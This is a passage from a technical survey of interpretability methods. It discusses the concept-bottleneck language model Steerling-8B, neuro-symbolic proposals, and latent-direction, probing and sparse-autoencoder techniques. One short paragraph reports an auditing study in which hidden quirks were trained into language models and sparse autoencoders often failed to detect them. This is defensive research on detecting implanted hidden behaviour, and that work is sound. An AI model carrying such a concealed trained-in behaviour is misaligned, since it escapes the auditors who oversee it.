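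A named variable can also carry information that its name does not describe, a problem that Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) described as *concept leakage*. In an example from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a variable named "sports" also encodes gender. Setting it to zero has exactly the effect on the output that the explanation predicts. But a user who only wanted less sport in the text has also removed information about gender, and cannot tell this from the explanation.

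### A vocabulary for a language model

Guide Labs, where Madsen and Ismail work, has applied this design to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Training the model required text labeled with concepts. Existing vocabularies were too narrow or consisted of single words, so the developers built their own from the training text. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each and had another language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, write tags for the topic, purpose and tone of each chunk. This produced 14 million different tags. The developers grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", and discarded incoherent groups. The Mistral model then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group.

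After merging near-duplicates, they had about 33,600 content concepts. They added their own short lists of labels for tone, references to demographic groups, and topics relevant to AI alignment, which brought the vocabulary to 33,732.

A much smaller model learned to assign these labels and applied them to about 11 billion chunks of training text. On new chunks, a judge model gave its labels an average score of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means that a concept is weakly present and 3 that it is moderately present. The original tags had averaged 3.62. The judge was Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which had also written the tags and named the concepts. Human raters checked small samples of the tags and concepts and gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the judge's.

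A language model can write a fluent name for a meaningless group of tags, so Madsen and colleagues also tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that occur unusually often in chunks with that label. Nine annotators saw only these words, proposed a name, and rated how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. The rating was at least 4 out of 5 in 55% of responses and 2 or lower in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The machine-written names averaged 3.98, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Decoys taken from other concepts averaged 2.72 if their wording was similar and 2.08 if they came from a nearby subject area.

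The machine-written names therefore summarise the word lists well. Madsen and colleagues caution that the study validates the labelling procedure but does not certify every concept. The study also tested only the labels and did not use Steerling-8B, so the ratings do not show what the model's variables encode.

### The concept module

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model for text that uses masks instead of noise. During training, a mask symbol replaces a random share of the tokens, and the network learns to predict the missing ones. To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 masks, fills in the token it predicts with the most confidence, and repeats until the block is complete.

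For each position, the network computes a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model multiplies $h$ by a matrix to obtain a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, a score that determines how probable the token is. The logit of token $y$ is the scalar product $W_y \cdot h$, where $W_y$ is the matrix row for that token. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

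$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

Each known concept $i$ has a learned vector $K_i$, and a small network computes its activation $k_i$, between 0 and 1, from $h$. The unknown concepts work the same way, with activations $u_j$ and vectors $U_j$, but have no labels. There are 101,196 of them, three for every known concept. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains of $h$. In the finished model, only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones enter the sums.

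Multiplication by $W_y$ is linear, so the logit splits in the same way:

$$W_y \cdot h = W_y \cdot \hat{k} + W_y \cdot \hat{u} + W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

Suppose that in a passage about elections the token "ballot" has a logit of 4.0, made up of 1.5 from known concepts, 2.0 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the residual. The known concept "ranked-choice voting" has an activation of 0.8, and its vector has a scalar product of 1.5 with the row for "ballot", so it contributes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the logit. Other known concepts contribute the remaining 0.3 of their total. Setting the activation of "ranked-choice voting" to zero while holding everything else fixed lowers the logit to exactly 2.8. Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, "ballot" then becomes about 3.3 times less likely relative to a token that the concept does not affect.

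### Four losses

The formula alone does not make the model use its concepts. Training minimises a sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{concept}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{indep}}$$

The language-modelling loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ rewards correct predictions of the masked tokens. The concept loss compares the activations of the known concepts with the labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the loss first combines the activations $k_t$ at the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

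$$k^{\mathrm{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. A single activation near 1 anywhere in the chunk is enough to bring the result close to 1, so the labels do not determine which words express the concept.

The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}$ trains the unknown concepts to reproduce the part of $h$ that the correctly labelled known concepts do not capture, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{indep}}$ penalises covariance between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ to keep the unknown concepts from repeating the known ones. The developers also drop the residual at random during training (at first in 10% of cases, later in 30%), which discourages the model from relying on it.

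To limit leakage, training often replaces the predicted activations of the known concepts with the correct labels. While the labels are in place, training on the language-modelling loss cannot make the activations store extra information. The replacement rate starts at 100%, falls to 50% during the main training run, and reaches zero by the end of a shorter second stage. Replacement has to end because nobody can label text that the model has yet to write. But once the model depends on its own activations, training again encourages leakage.

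### Tracing an output

For any chunk of output, Steerling-8B can list the concepts that contributed most, the words of the prompt that mattered most, and related passages from the training text. It computes the concept list directly from the decomposition by adding up each concept's contributions over the tokens in the chunk.

To measure the influence of a word in the prompt, one would ideally compare the logit with its value without that word. An ordinary autoregressive model has no input that represents a missing word. Replacing the word with a blank or zero produces an input unlike anything in the model's training, so the result may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the word's importance. Steerling-8B was trained with masks throughout, so it can treat a mask as missing information. Its developers use integrated gradients, which moves in small steps from the vector for the mask to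 the vector for the actual word and adds up how strongly the logit responds along the way. Madsen and colleagues' description of this as a path through states that the model was trained on is accurate only at the two ends, because the points between them are blends of a mask and a word, which never occur in training.

The developers stored a vector for each of the 11 billion chunks of training text. To find text related to a chunk of output, they average the output chunk's hidden states into one vector and retrieve the stored chunks whose vectors point in the most similar direction. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' post announcing the model, says this shows where "the model's knowledge originates". Madsen and colleagues are more careful and state that they do not claim the retrieved text influenced the output.

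The similarity between a retrieved passage and Steerling-8B's output is measured by another model's standard. Madsen and colleagues require the scores to reflect the model's own representation, which holds automatically if the same encoder serves prediction and retrieval. But the stored vectors come from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and the developers trained a network with about 15 million parameters to translate Steerling-8B's vectors into that model's space. In one test, the compressed index returned the right chunk among its first ten results for 96.8% of queries, but the queries were chunks from the index itself, so the test did not involve this translation.

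### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues argue that explanations of ordinary models are unreliable because nothing in training makes them correct. They call a model inherently interpretable for a given kind of explanation if its training procedure satisfies five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | How Steerling-8B is meant to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | Concept vectors feed into the logits |
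| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance | The last step is linear |
| Validity | Training covers the states that the intervention creates | Masks and, later, added concept vectors appear in training |
| Interpretation | The description of a variable matches what it encodes | Labels and the concept loss |
| Coverage | The variables account for a stated share of the output, and the rest is reported | Reconstruction loss, residual dropout and a reported residual |

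The first three conditions concern the model's computation, and the last two concern how that computation relates to human meaning. Leakage violates the interpretation condition even when the first three hold. Madsen and colleagues also say that the definition does not promise "total mechanistic transparency".

All the measurements below come from Guide Labs, and neither the paper nor the release post includes an independent evaluation. The company has published the base model's weights and code, so others can test it.

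### Exact arithmetic and opaque computation

The decomposition of a logit is exact because the residual is defined as whatever remains of $h$ after subtracting the other two parts. Even with random vectors in place of the 33,732 concept vectors, the residual would absorb the difference and the sum would still be correct. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that if the residual contributed most of the logit, the decomposition would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". An explanation therefore also needs evidence that the concepts account for the prediction and match their names.

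The decomposition is also exact only for the last step. It shows that "ranked-choice voting" added 1.2 to the logit of "ballot", but not why the concept was active. The concept's activation is computed from $h$, which comes from all the layers of a network as opaque as any other language model of its size. If the concept became active because the network processed a word in the prompt incorrectly, the explanation would look the same.

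This matters when someone uses the concepts to control the model. To steer the output towards a concept, the developers add a multiple of its vector $K_i$ to the hidden states in several earlier layers, so the change passes through part of the opaque network before it reaches the concept module. In a first test with 72 random concepts, a judge model scored the generated text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The harmonic mean of the two scores is low if either is low.

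| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept name and description in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The first three rows come from a model that had completed only the main run. Steering put more of the concept into the text than a prompt did, but it damaged the writing. Roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active at any steering strength, even though the developers were adding the concept's own vector. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model had not been trained with added vectors, so steering did not satisfy their validity condition. In the second stage, they included short phases in which they added concept vectors and trained the model to activate the matching concept and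 produce related words. This improved both scores and raised the harmonic mean to about the level a simple prompt had achieved in the earlier model.

One way to suppress a concept is to subtract its contribution from every logit. When the developers did this for a concept named "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept's vector had been lowering their logits. The developers now subtract only positive contributions. This avoids the unrelated tokens, but it no longer removes the full contribution that the explanation assigns to the concept.

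### What the named concepts explain

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues calculate *concept contribution*, the share of a logit that comes from known and unknown concepts together:

$$\frac{|a| + |b|}{|a| + |b| + |r|}$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $r$ are the parts of the logit that come from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual. In the example with the token "ballot", the share is (1.5 + 2.0)/4.0 = 0.875. Steerling-8B averaged 0.876 on new text after the second stage. Because the share includes the unknown concepts, a logit with 3.5 from unknown concepts, 0.5 from the residual and nothing from the known ones would also score 0.875. The known concepts, which are the named ones, supply 37.5% of the logit in the "ballot" example. The corresponding average for Steerling-8B would be more informative, but it does not appear in the paper's main results or the release post.

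Researchers have to study an unknown concept after training to learn what it means, as they would a feature that a sparse autoencoder extracts from an ordinary model, so this part of the explanation is post-hoc. The unknown concepts also limit one of the main arguments for the design. Madsen and colleagues object to post-hoc explanations partly because two models that perform equally well can work differently inside and give contradictory explanations. They argue that a fixed vocabulary addresses this by giving every training run the same variables to report. This is true of the names of the known concepts, but no label fixes the 101,196 unknown ones, so a second run could divide the same information among them differently, much as growth and stress could be rotated in the gene example.

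Guide Labs reports several checks on what the known concepts mean. One check lists the tokens whose logits a concept's vector raises most, and a judge model rates how well they fit the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that the tokens mostly fit and 3 means that a significant number are off-topic. The judge is again the Mistral model that named the content concepts.

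Another check measures how well the model detects known concepts in new text. The concept loss is low, at 0.002, but nearly all of the 33,732 labels are absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight per chunk in its own test, and at that rate a predictor that gave every concept the same small probability would also score about 0.002. The release post reports a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case where a concept is present scores higher than one where it is absent.

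These checks do not rule out leakage. A variable could detect sport reliably and make the right words more likely, while small differences in its activation also carried information about gender. To detect this, a researcher would have to test whether a variable's activations predict attributes other than the one it is named for. The independence loss cannot replace this test, because it compares the known channel with the unknown one and detects only linear dependence.

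How well a name matches its variable also depends on the labels, which another language model assigned to the text. Supervision solves part of the identifiability problem, because the labels determine which direction is called "sport". But the labels are not evidence that the categories correspond to whatever led people to write the text. Most of the categories describe topics, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, so users can often learn from a list of concepts what an answer is about, but not why the model gave that answer rather than another on the same topic.

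### Scale and the cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that larger models become more interpretable. They trained small autoregressive and diffusion models with the concept module and fitted curves relating compute to four measures: concept loss, independence loss, concept contribution and the match between names and tokens. All four improved with compute. The curves had an R² of 0.49 to 0.75, so they left about a quarter to a half of the variation between models unexplained. Curves with separate terms for model size and amount of training text fitted better, with an R² of 0.62 to 0.94.

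Steerling-8B was broadly in line with the predictions for three of the measures. From compute alone, the curves predicted a concept contribution of 0.915 and a name match of 3.87, slightly better than the measured 0.876 and 3.77. The independence loss, for which lower is better, is harder to judge. The measured 1.55 is better than the 2.16 predicted by the simpler curve but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by the curve that fitted the small models better. When the developers then trained the model to follow instructions, the loss rose to 2.86, a sign that known and unknown concepts overlapped more, while concept contribution and the name match improved slightly.

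Interpretability may also reduce capability. Madsen and colleagues compared small models with and without the module. With the module, loss fell somewhat faster as compute increased, in both the autoregressive and the diffusion models. They conclude that the module increases loss by a small amount that does not grow with scale. They consider the faster improvement exaggerated, because the vocabulary has the same size in every model. The module therefore makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but about 4% in Steerling-8B, which puts the small concept models at an unusual disadvantage.

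The comparison also covers a limited range of compute. The target budgets for the small models span a factor of about 50, although Madsen and colleagues describe the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times the largest of these budgets. The better of two extrapolations predicted a loss of 2.61 for it, and the simpler one predicted 2.25. The measured loss was 2.72, so the model gave the correct tokens roughly 10% less probability than the better extrapolation predicted. Developers can therefore forecast the loss of a concept model fairly well. The forecast does not show how much the concepts affect the loss at this size, because measuring that would require a second eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same text without the module.

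Guide Labs instead compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The table shows average scores in per cent across seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
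| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model is about 6 points below the average of the other six. The instruction-following version is about 12 points below the average of its five competitors, and more than 20 points below LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model. Madsen and colleagues point out that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. They also list mistakes they made that were unrelated to concepts, including too little mathematics and code in the training text and a schedule that masked too many tokens late in the main run. These differences make it impossible to say how much of the gap is due to the concept module.

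A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence that restricting a model to concepts reduces its capability. A model trained without a residual would have to compute every logit from known and unknown concepts, so its concept contribution would be 1 by construction. The developers compared this design with the usual one in models of about one billion parameters, and the version without a residual was enough less capable that they kept the residual. Guide Labs also reports that deleting the residual from the trained eight-billion-parameter model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both findings can be true, because the larger model could use the residual during training and the reported effect covers only some tasks.

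### Several checkpoints instead of one

Steerling-8B exposes its concepts only at one layer, immediately before the output. Yang argues that this is not enough for auditing a language model, especially when the model controls an agent that can spend money or drive a vehicle. A long computation may go wrong well before the last layer, and an auditor who sees only that layer can't tell where. Yang proposes a stricter standard, *generative interpretability*, which requires a model to compute through several intermediate states. Each state has a meaning people can read without additional tools, and changing one necessarily affects the steps that depend on it.

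Yang prefers to meet this standard with a *neuro-symbolic model*, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In Yang's example, a system handling a customer's refund request represents the amount as an explicit value, so the company can check and correct it before paying. An existing model of this kind is NLProlog, which answers questions by building a proof from named predicates. A person can inspect the steps of the proof, but the neural network's scoring of how similar two expressions are within each step remains opaque. Yang does not want every part of the model to be readable. Neural networks represent many more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap, and Yang argues that strictly assigning one meaning to each direction would destroy this capacity.

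The paper contains no experiments. Yang cites Basu and colleagues (2026) as evidence that a single concept layer is not enough. They found that steering did not reliably correct a language model's errors even when the model's internal representations contained the right information. Yang's theoretical support is Poggio's result that every efficiently computable function can be built from simple functions arranged in a graph. This makes intermediate steps plausible but does not show that a language model's steps correspond to anything a person would recognise. A readable checkpoint would also leave the computation before it unexplained, as in Steerling-8B, but the refund system's operator could still stop a wrong payment without knowing how the error arose.

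Yang notes that existing neuro-symbolic models mostly follow a fixed procedure for one task, and that nobody has a general method for deciding which knowledge should take the form of rules. Exact rules suit the correctness of computer code, for example, but whether two words are near-synonyms is a matter of degree. The most basic difficulty is finding a system of symbols that covers as broad a range of subjects as a general language model. The Cyc project, begun in the 1980s, tried to build one by hand and has paused in recent years. Yang suggests automatically merging the many specialised systems that already exist, and describes this as work in progress.

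## Reading the insides of a trained generative model

The developers of Steerling-8B decided before training which of its variables would have names. Most generative models have no variables named in advance, so anyone who wants to know what makes a generated face smile has to record the trained network's activations and work out what they represent.

### Directions in latent space

The simplest technique looks for a direction in latent space along which one property of the image changes. In *GANSpace* (2020), Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues found such directions with principal component analysis, which returns the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. Running it on the noise vector $z$ would not help, because the normal distribution of $z$ has no preferred direction. But some GANs first turn $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$, and training gives the cloud of $w$ vectors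 a shape. The researchers generated many of these vectors, computed the principal components, and added multiples of a component $v$ to the vector behind an image:

$$x' = g(w + \alpha v)$$

Here $g$ is the rest of the generator and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Some of the directions found this way changed the viewpoint, the lighting or the age of a face. The method needs no labels, but a person has to look at the images and name each component. A component that accounts for a lot of variation can still mix several properties.

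Labels allow a more specific search. For InterFaceGAN (2020), Shen, Gu and colleagues generated many faces and used a classifier to label each one for attributes such as glasses. They then fitted a flat boundary in latent space between the vectors that produced faces with glasses and those that produced faces without them. They used the direction perpendicular to this boundary as the direction for glasses, since any vector moved far enough along it crosses the boundary.

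This direction can have side effects. Older people wear glasses more often, so a generator trained on photographs may age a face when someone adds glasses to it. If $n_g$ and $n_a$ are unit vectors for glasses and age, a partial remedy is to use

$$n_g' = n_g - (n_g \cdot n_a)\,n_a$$

If the scalar product is 0.5, for instance, this subtracts half of the age direction. Moving along $n_g'$ does not change the linear age score, but the face may still look older because the generator is nonlinear and the flat boundary only approximates how it represents age.

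*Discovering Interpretable Directions*, the source of the smile vector described earlier, applies both approaches to the h-space of diffusion models, finding directions as principal components and from labelled images. It uses the same kind of subtraction to reduce side effects. It also finds directions specific to a single image by calculating which small changes to the h-space activations would alter the denoising network's output most. Unlike a GAN edit, which changes one vector once, an h-space edit has to specify what happens at every denoising step.

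### Information that is present but not used

The boundary for glasses is an example of a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. If a probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the property, but the network might not use that information to produce its output.

Suppose that one layer of a face generator has two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Both equal 1 when the face smiles and −1 when it does not, but the later layers use only $h_1$. A probe on $h_2$ would detect smiles with 100% accuracy even though the generator ignores $h_2$. Testing more images would not reveal this, because the two activations agree in every image. Setting $h_2$ to −1 while leaving $h_1$ at 1 would reveal it, because the face would still smile. Showing that a model uses an activation therefore requires an intervention, since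 observation cannot separate two quantities that always occur together.

Changing a single activation can also give misleading results. If the later layers produced a smile whenever *either* of two activations was 1, switching off one of them would change nothing, even though the generator uses both. Researchers therefore test groups of activations as well as single ones. They also keep the changes moderate, so that the activations stay close to the values they took during training.

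*GAN Dissection* (2019), by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, applied both kinds of test to single units. A unit in an image generator is one channel of a layer, and it produces a coarse map of numbers covering the picture. The researchers enlarged this map to the image's size, kept the area where the unit was most active, and compared that area with the output of a segmentation network, which gives each pixel a label such as tree, door or sky. They scored the match by dividing the overlap by the total area covered by either the unit or the label. If a unit is active on 200 pixels, trees cover 250, and 150 pixels belong to both, the score is 150/300 = 0.5.

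This first step only shows that the unit's activity coincides with trees. Bau and colleagues then set groups of matching units to zero and measured how much of the object disappeared. In a generator of church scenes, switching off the tree units removed trees. The effect of switching units on depended on the context. Door units, for example, could add a door to a building but not to the sky. The researchers also found units that caused visible flaws, and disabling them improved the images.

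The method can only find objects that the segmentation network recognises, so it misses properties such as mood or artistic style. It also works best when a concept has its own units, but networks often spread a concept over many units, and many units respond to several unrelated concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

One explanation for such mixed units is the overlap of concepts mentioned in the previous section, known as *superposition*. Each feature has its own direction, and the overlap can work if only a few features are active at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these features. It takes an activation vector $h$ from the network under study, computes a long list of mostly zero feature activations $a$, and rebuilds the vector from them:

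$$a = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_j a_j d_j + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder holds a direction $d_j$ for it. The function $\sigma$ sets small or negative values to zero. Standard training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1\,\big]$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second adds up the feature activations, so minimising it tends to leave few features active. Take a vector $h = (3, 4)$ and a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activations of 3, 4 and 0 rebuild the vector exactly, and so do 0, 0 and 5. With λ = 0.1, the first solution has a loss of 0.7 and the second 0.5, so training pushes the activations towards the second. Newer designs such as TopK drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest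 activations.

The preference for short descriptions is an assumption about the network, and it can be wrong. If the network in the example used the first two features together, training would still reward the SAE for merging them into a third. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known failures. In other failures, one concept splits across several features, or a general feature doesn't respond to certain cases because more specialised features respond to those cases instead.

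To interpret a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common, often with help from a language model. Early work on small language models found features for DNA sequences and legal terms, and later projects extended the method to large models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers can then change a feature's activation, put the rebuilt vector back into the network and see how the output changes.

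In diffusion models, SAEs can also show how the image takes shape during denoising. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained SAEs on activations from several denoising stages of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Before the first denoising step was complete, the positions of the active features already predicted the final layout surprisingly well. Changing features early could rearrange the composition. By the middle stages the composition was settled, but changes could still alter the style, and towards the end they affected only minor textures. A feature's effect therefore depends on when it is changed, so an explanation such as "this feature places a tree on the left" also has to name the stage.

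All of these interventions work with the reconstruction $\hat{h}$, which differs slightly from the network's own activation. *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests how much this matters in a language model. It replaces an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, measures how far the next-token probabilities move, and compares this with the effect of changing the activation by the same amount in a random direction. The reconstruction shifts the probabilities significantly more, so the small part of the activation that an SAE misses has an unusually large effect on the model's predictions.

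### Random features as a baseline

An SAE always returns features, and a language model can name many of them. To find out how meaningful these features are, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

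When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true features. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200. A feature counted as found if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the true one. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were common and most were rare, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them from the most common ones. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

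Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that were partly prevented from learning. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, using 500 million tokens of web text. In the *frozen decoder* version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values and only the encoder was trained. In the *frozen encoder* version, the rules for when a feature responds stayed random, apart from a threshold. In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, each feature direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

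They compared these versions on standard tests. For the interpretability score, one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts will activate it. Half of the texts do, so guessing scores 0.5. *Sparse probing* measures how well the best one or five features predict a property such as a person's profession. The causal test, RAVEL, transfers feature activations from one word to another. Moving activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language people speak there.

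The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active features.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

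The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs and that passing the standard tests does not establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Saying that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong, because the comparison uses whichever baseline does best on each test. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does badly on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. In statistical tests across models, layers and SAE types, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each version had only three training runs, so a difference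 that is not significant could still be real.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its features can still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its directions being able to reach a given true feature exactly is below $10^{-315}$, but a partial match is much easier. A vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. In a stricter version with a minimum cosine of 0.95, which allows a cosine of up to about 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, the causal score fell only slightly, to 0.681.

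The fully frozen decoder is the cleaner baseline, and its causal score of 0.554 is best compared with 0.5, the score of an edit that does nothing. The score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, and such an edit would get 0 on the first part and 1 on the second. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained SAE. The baselines match the trained SAE there, but possibly because none of the edits worked.

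The interpretability and probing results are harder to dismiss. Among tens of thousands of features, a test can find one that happens to track a profession or a language even if its direction is random. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights get interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs on trained models. Regularities in text partly persist through a random network, so a feature with a convincing name may describe the text rather than anything the model learned.

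### Tests that can tell the difference

None of the other recent studies discussed here directly rebuts Korznikov and colleagues, but several bear on whether better tests would change the result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE tests. He ran each test five times on the same SAE, from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B that Korznikov and colleagues used. For probing with one feature, two SAEs had to differ by at least 0.035 for a single run of each to separate them reliably. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder in the table above is 0.029. A newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, could detect differences of 0.004. Part of the apparent tie may therefore come from the original test's imprecision.

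Two other tests in SAEBench gave misleading scores. One trains a probe on deliberately biased data, for instance data in which all doctors are men, and measures how much switching off the gender features reduces the bias. The other measures whether switching off features for one class damages the probe for that class more than the probes for related classes. When Chanin applied these tests to SAEs at different points in their training, switching off 500 features at a time, the scores fell as training went on, so the tests favoured untrained SAEs. Even the better tests did not reliably distinguish similar designs, and on several of them, a different design scored highest in each of three training runs.

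Klotz and colleagues built a test that separates trained from untrained sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used CLIP and DINOv2, two networks that represent images but do not generate them. People had already labelled the images with attributes, such as a striped belly on a bird. For each attribute, a search procedure picks the feature whose activity best fits the labels, then adds more features as long as they improve the fit, since an SAE may split one concept across several features. Klotz and colleagues then created pairs of images that differ in only one attribute, such as a solid or striped belly, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as expected.

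Klotz and colleagues found that only two of their measures, the match with the labels and the response to the paired images, reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less accurately to the paired images, because a bigger pool offers more features that fit the labels by coincidence. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Their baseline, an SAE with random weights throughout, is easier to beat than the partly trained baselines of Korznikov and colleagues. Because Klotz and colleagues change the image and not the network's activations, a good score shows that a feature follows the attribute, not that the network uses the feature.

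*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests the second point in a toy model with known features. It matches the features of a good SAE and a deliberately degraded one to 22 true features by direction. In the good SAE, switching off a matched feature typically affected its target about 169 times as much as everything else. In the degraded SAE, switching off 17 of the 22 matched features had no effect, because they were never active when the true feature appeared on its own. Two features in the good SAE also had no effect, even though their directions matched the true ones almost perfectly, with cosines above 0.9999. An SAE feature consists of a direction and a rule for when it responds, and comparing directions does not test the rule.

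A further test is whether a second SAE, trained on the same activations from a different random start, finds the same features. Bright Liu studied this in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, using a small network that had learned modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after 20 passes through the data, but at that point the feature directions from two runs agreed no better than random ones. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 further passes and levelled off at a cosine similarity of 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. Liu reports the same pattern in language models with up to 410 million parameters. Training that ends when reconstruction levels off may therefore end before the features are stable, which could explain part of the weakness that Korznikov and colleagues found. Even at a similarity of 0.73, two explanations of the same network still differ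 considerably.

Practical tasks can test SAEs without requiring anyone to identify the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* applies SAEs to probing when data are scarce, classes are unbalanced, labels are wrong or the kind of text changes. Chanin cites it as one reason to doubt SAEs compared with methods that learn directly from labels. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests whether SAEs can detect quirks about Italian food or military submarines that researchers had trained into language models with a billion parameters. On ordinary prompts, the relevant SAE features rose above noise in only one of twelve modified models. On prompts chosen to trigger the quirk, they did so in all five submarine models tested but in only one of the Italian food models, and there only on one measure. An auditor who doesn't yet know which quirk to look for, however, would have to rely on ordinary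 prompts. These results come from a single dictionary for one layer, so other SAEs might do better.

### Translating a whole layer

SAEs break activations into thousands of features and leave the naming for later. If researchers already know which concepts interest them, they can instead train a network to translate a layer into those concepts. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) proposed the *invertible interpretation network* for this purpose. It takes the activations $h$ of a trained model and rearranges their information into blocks:

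$$T(h) = (c_0, c_1, \dots, c_K)$$

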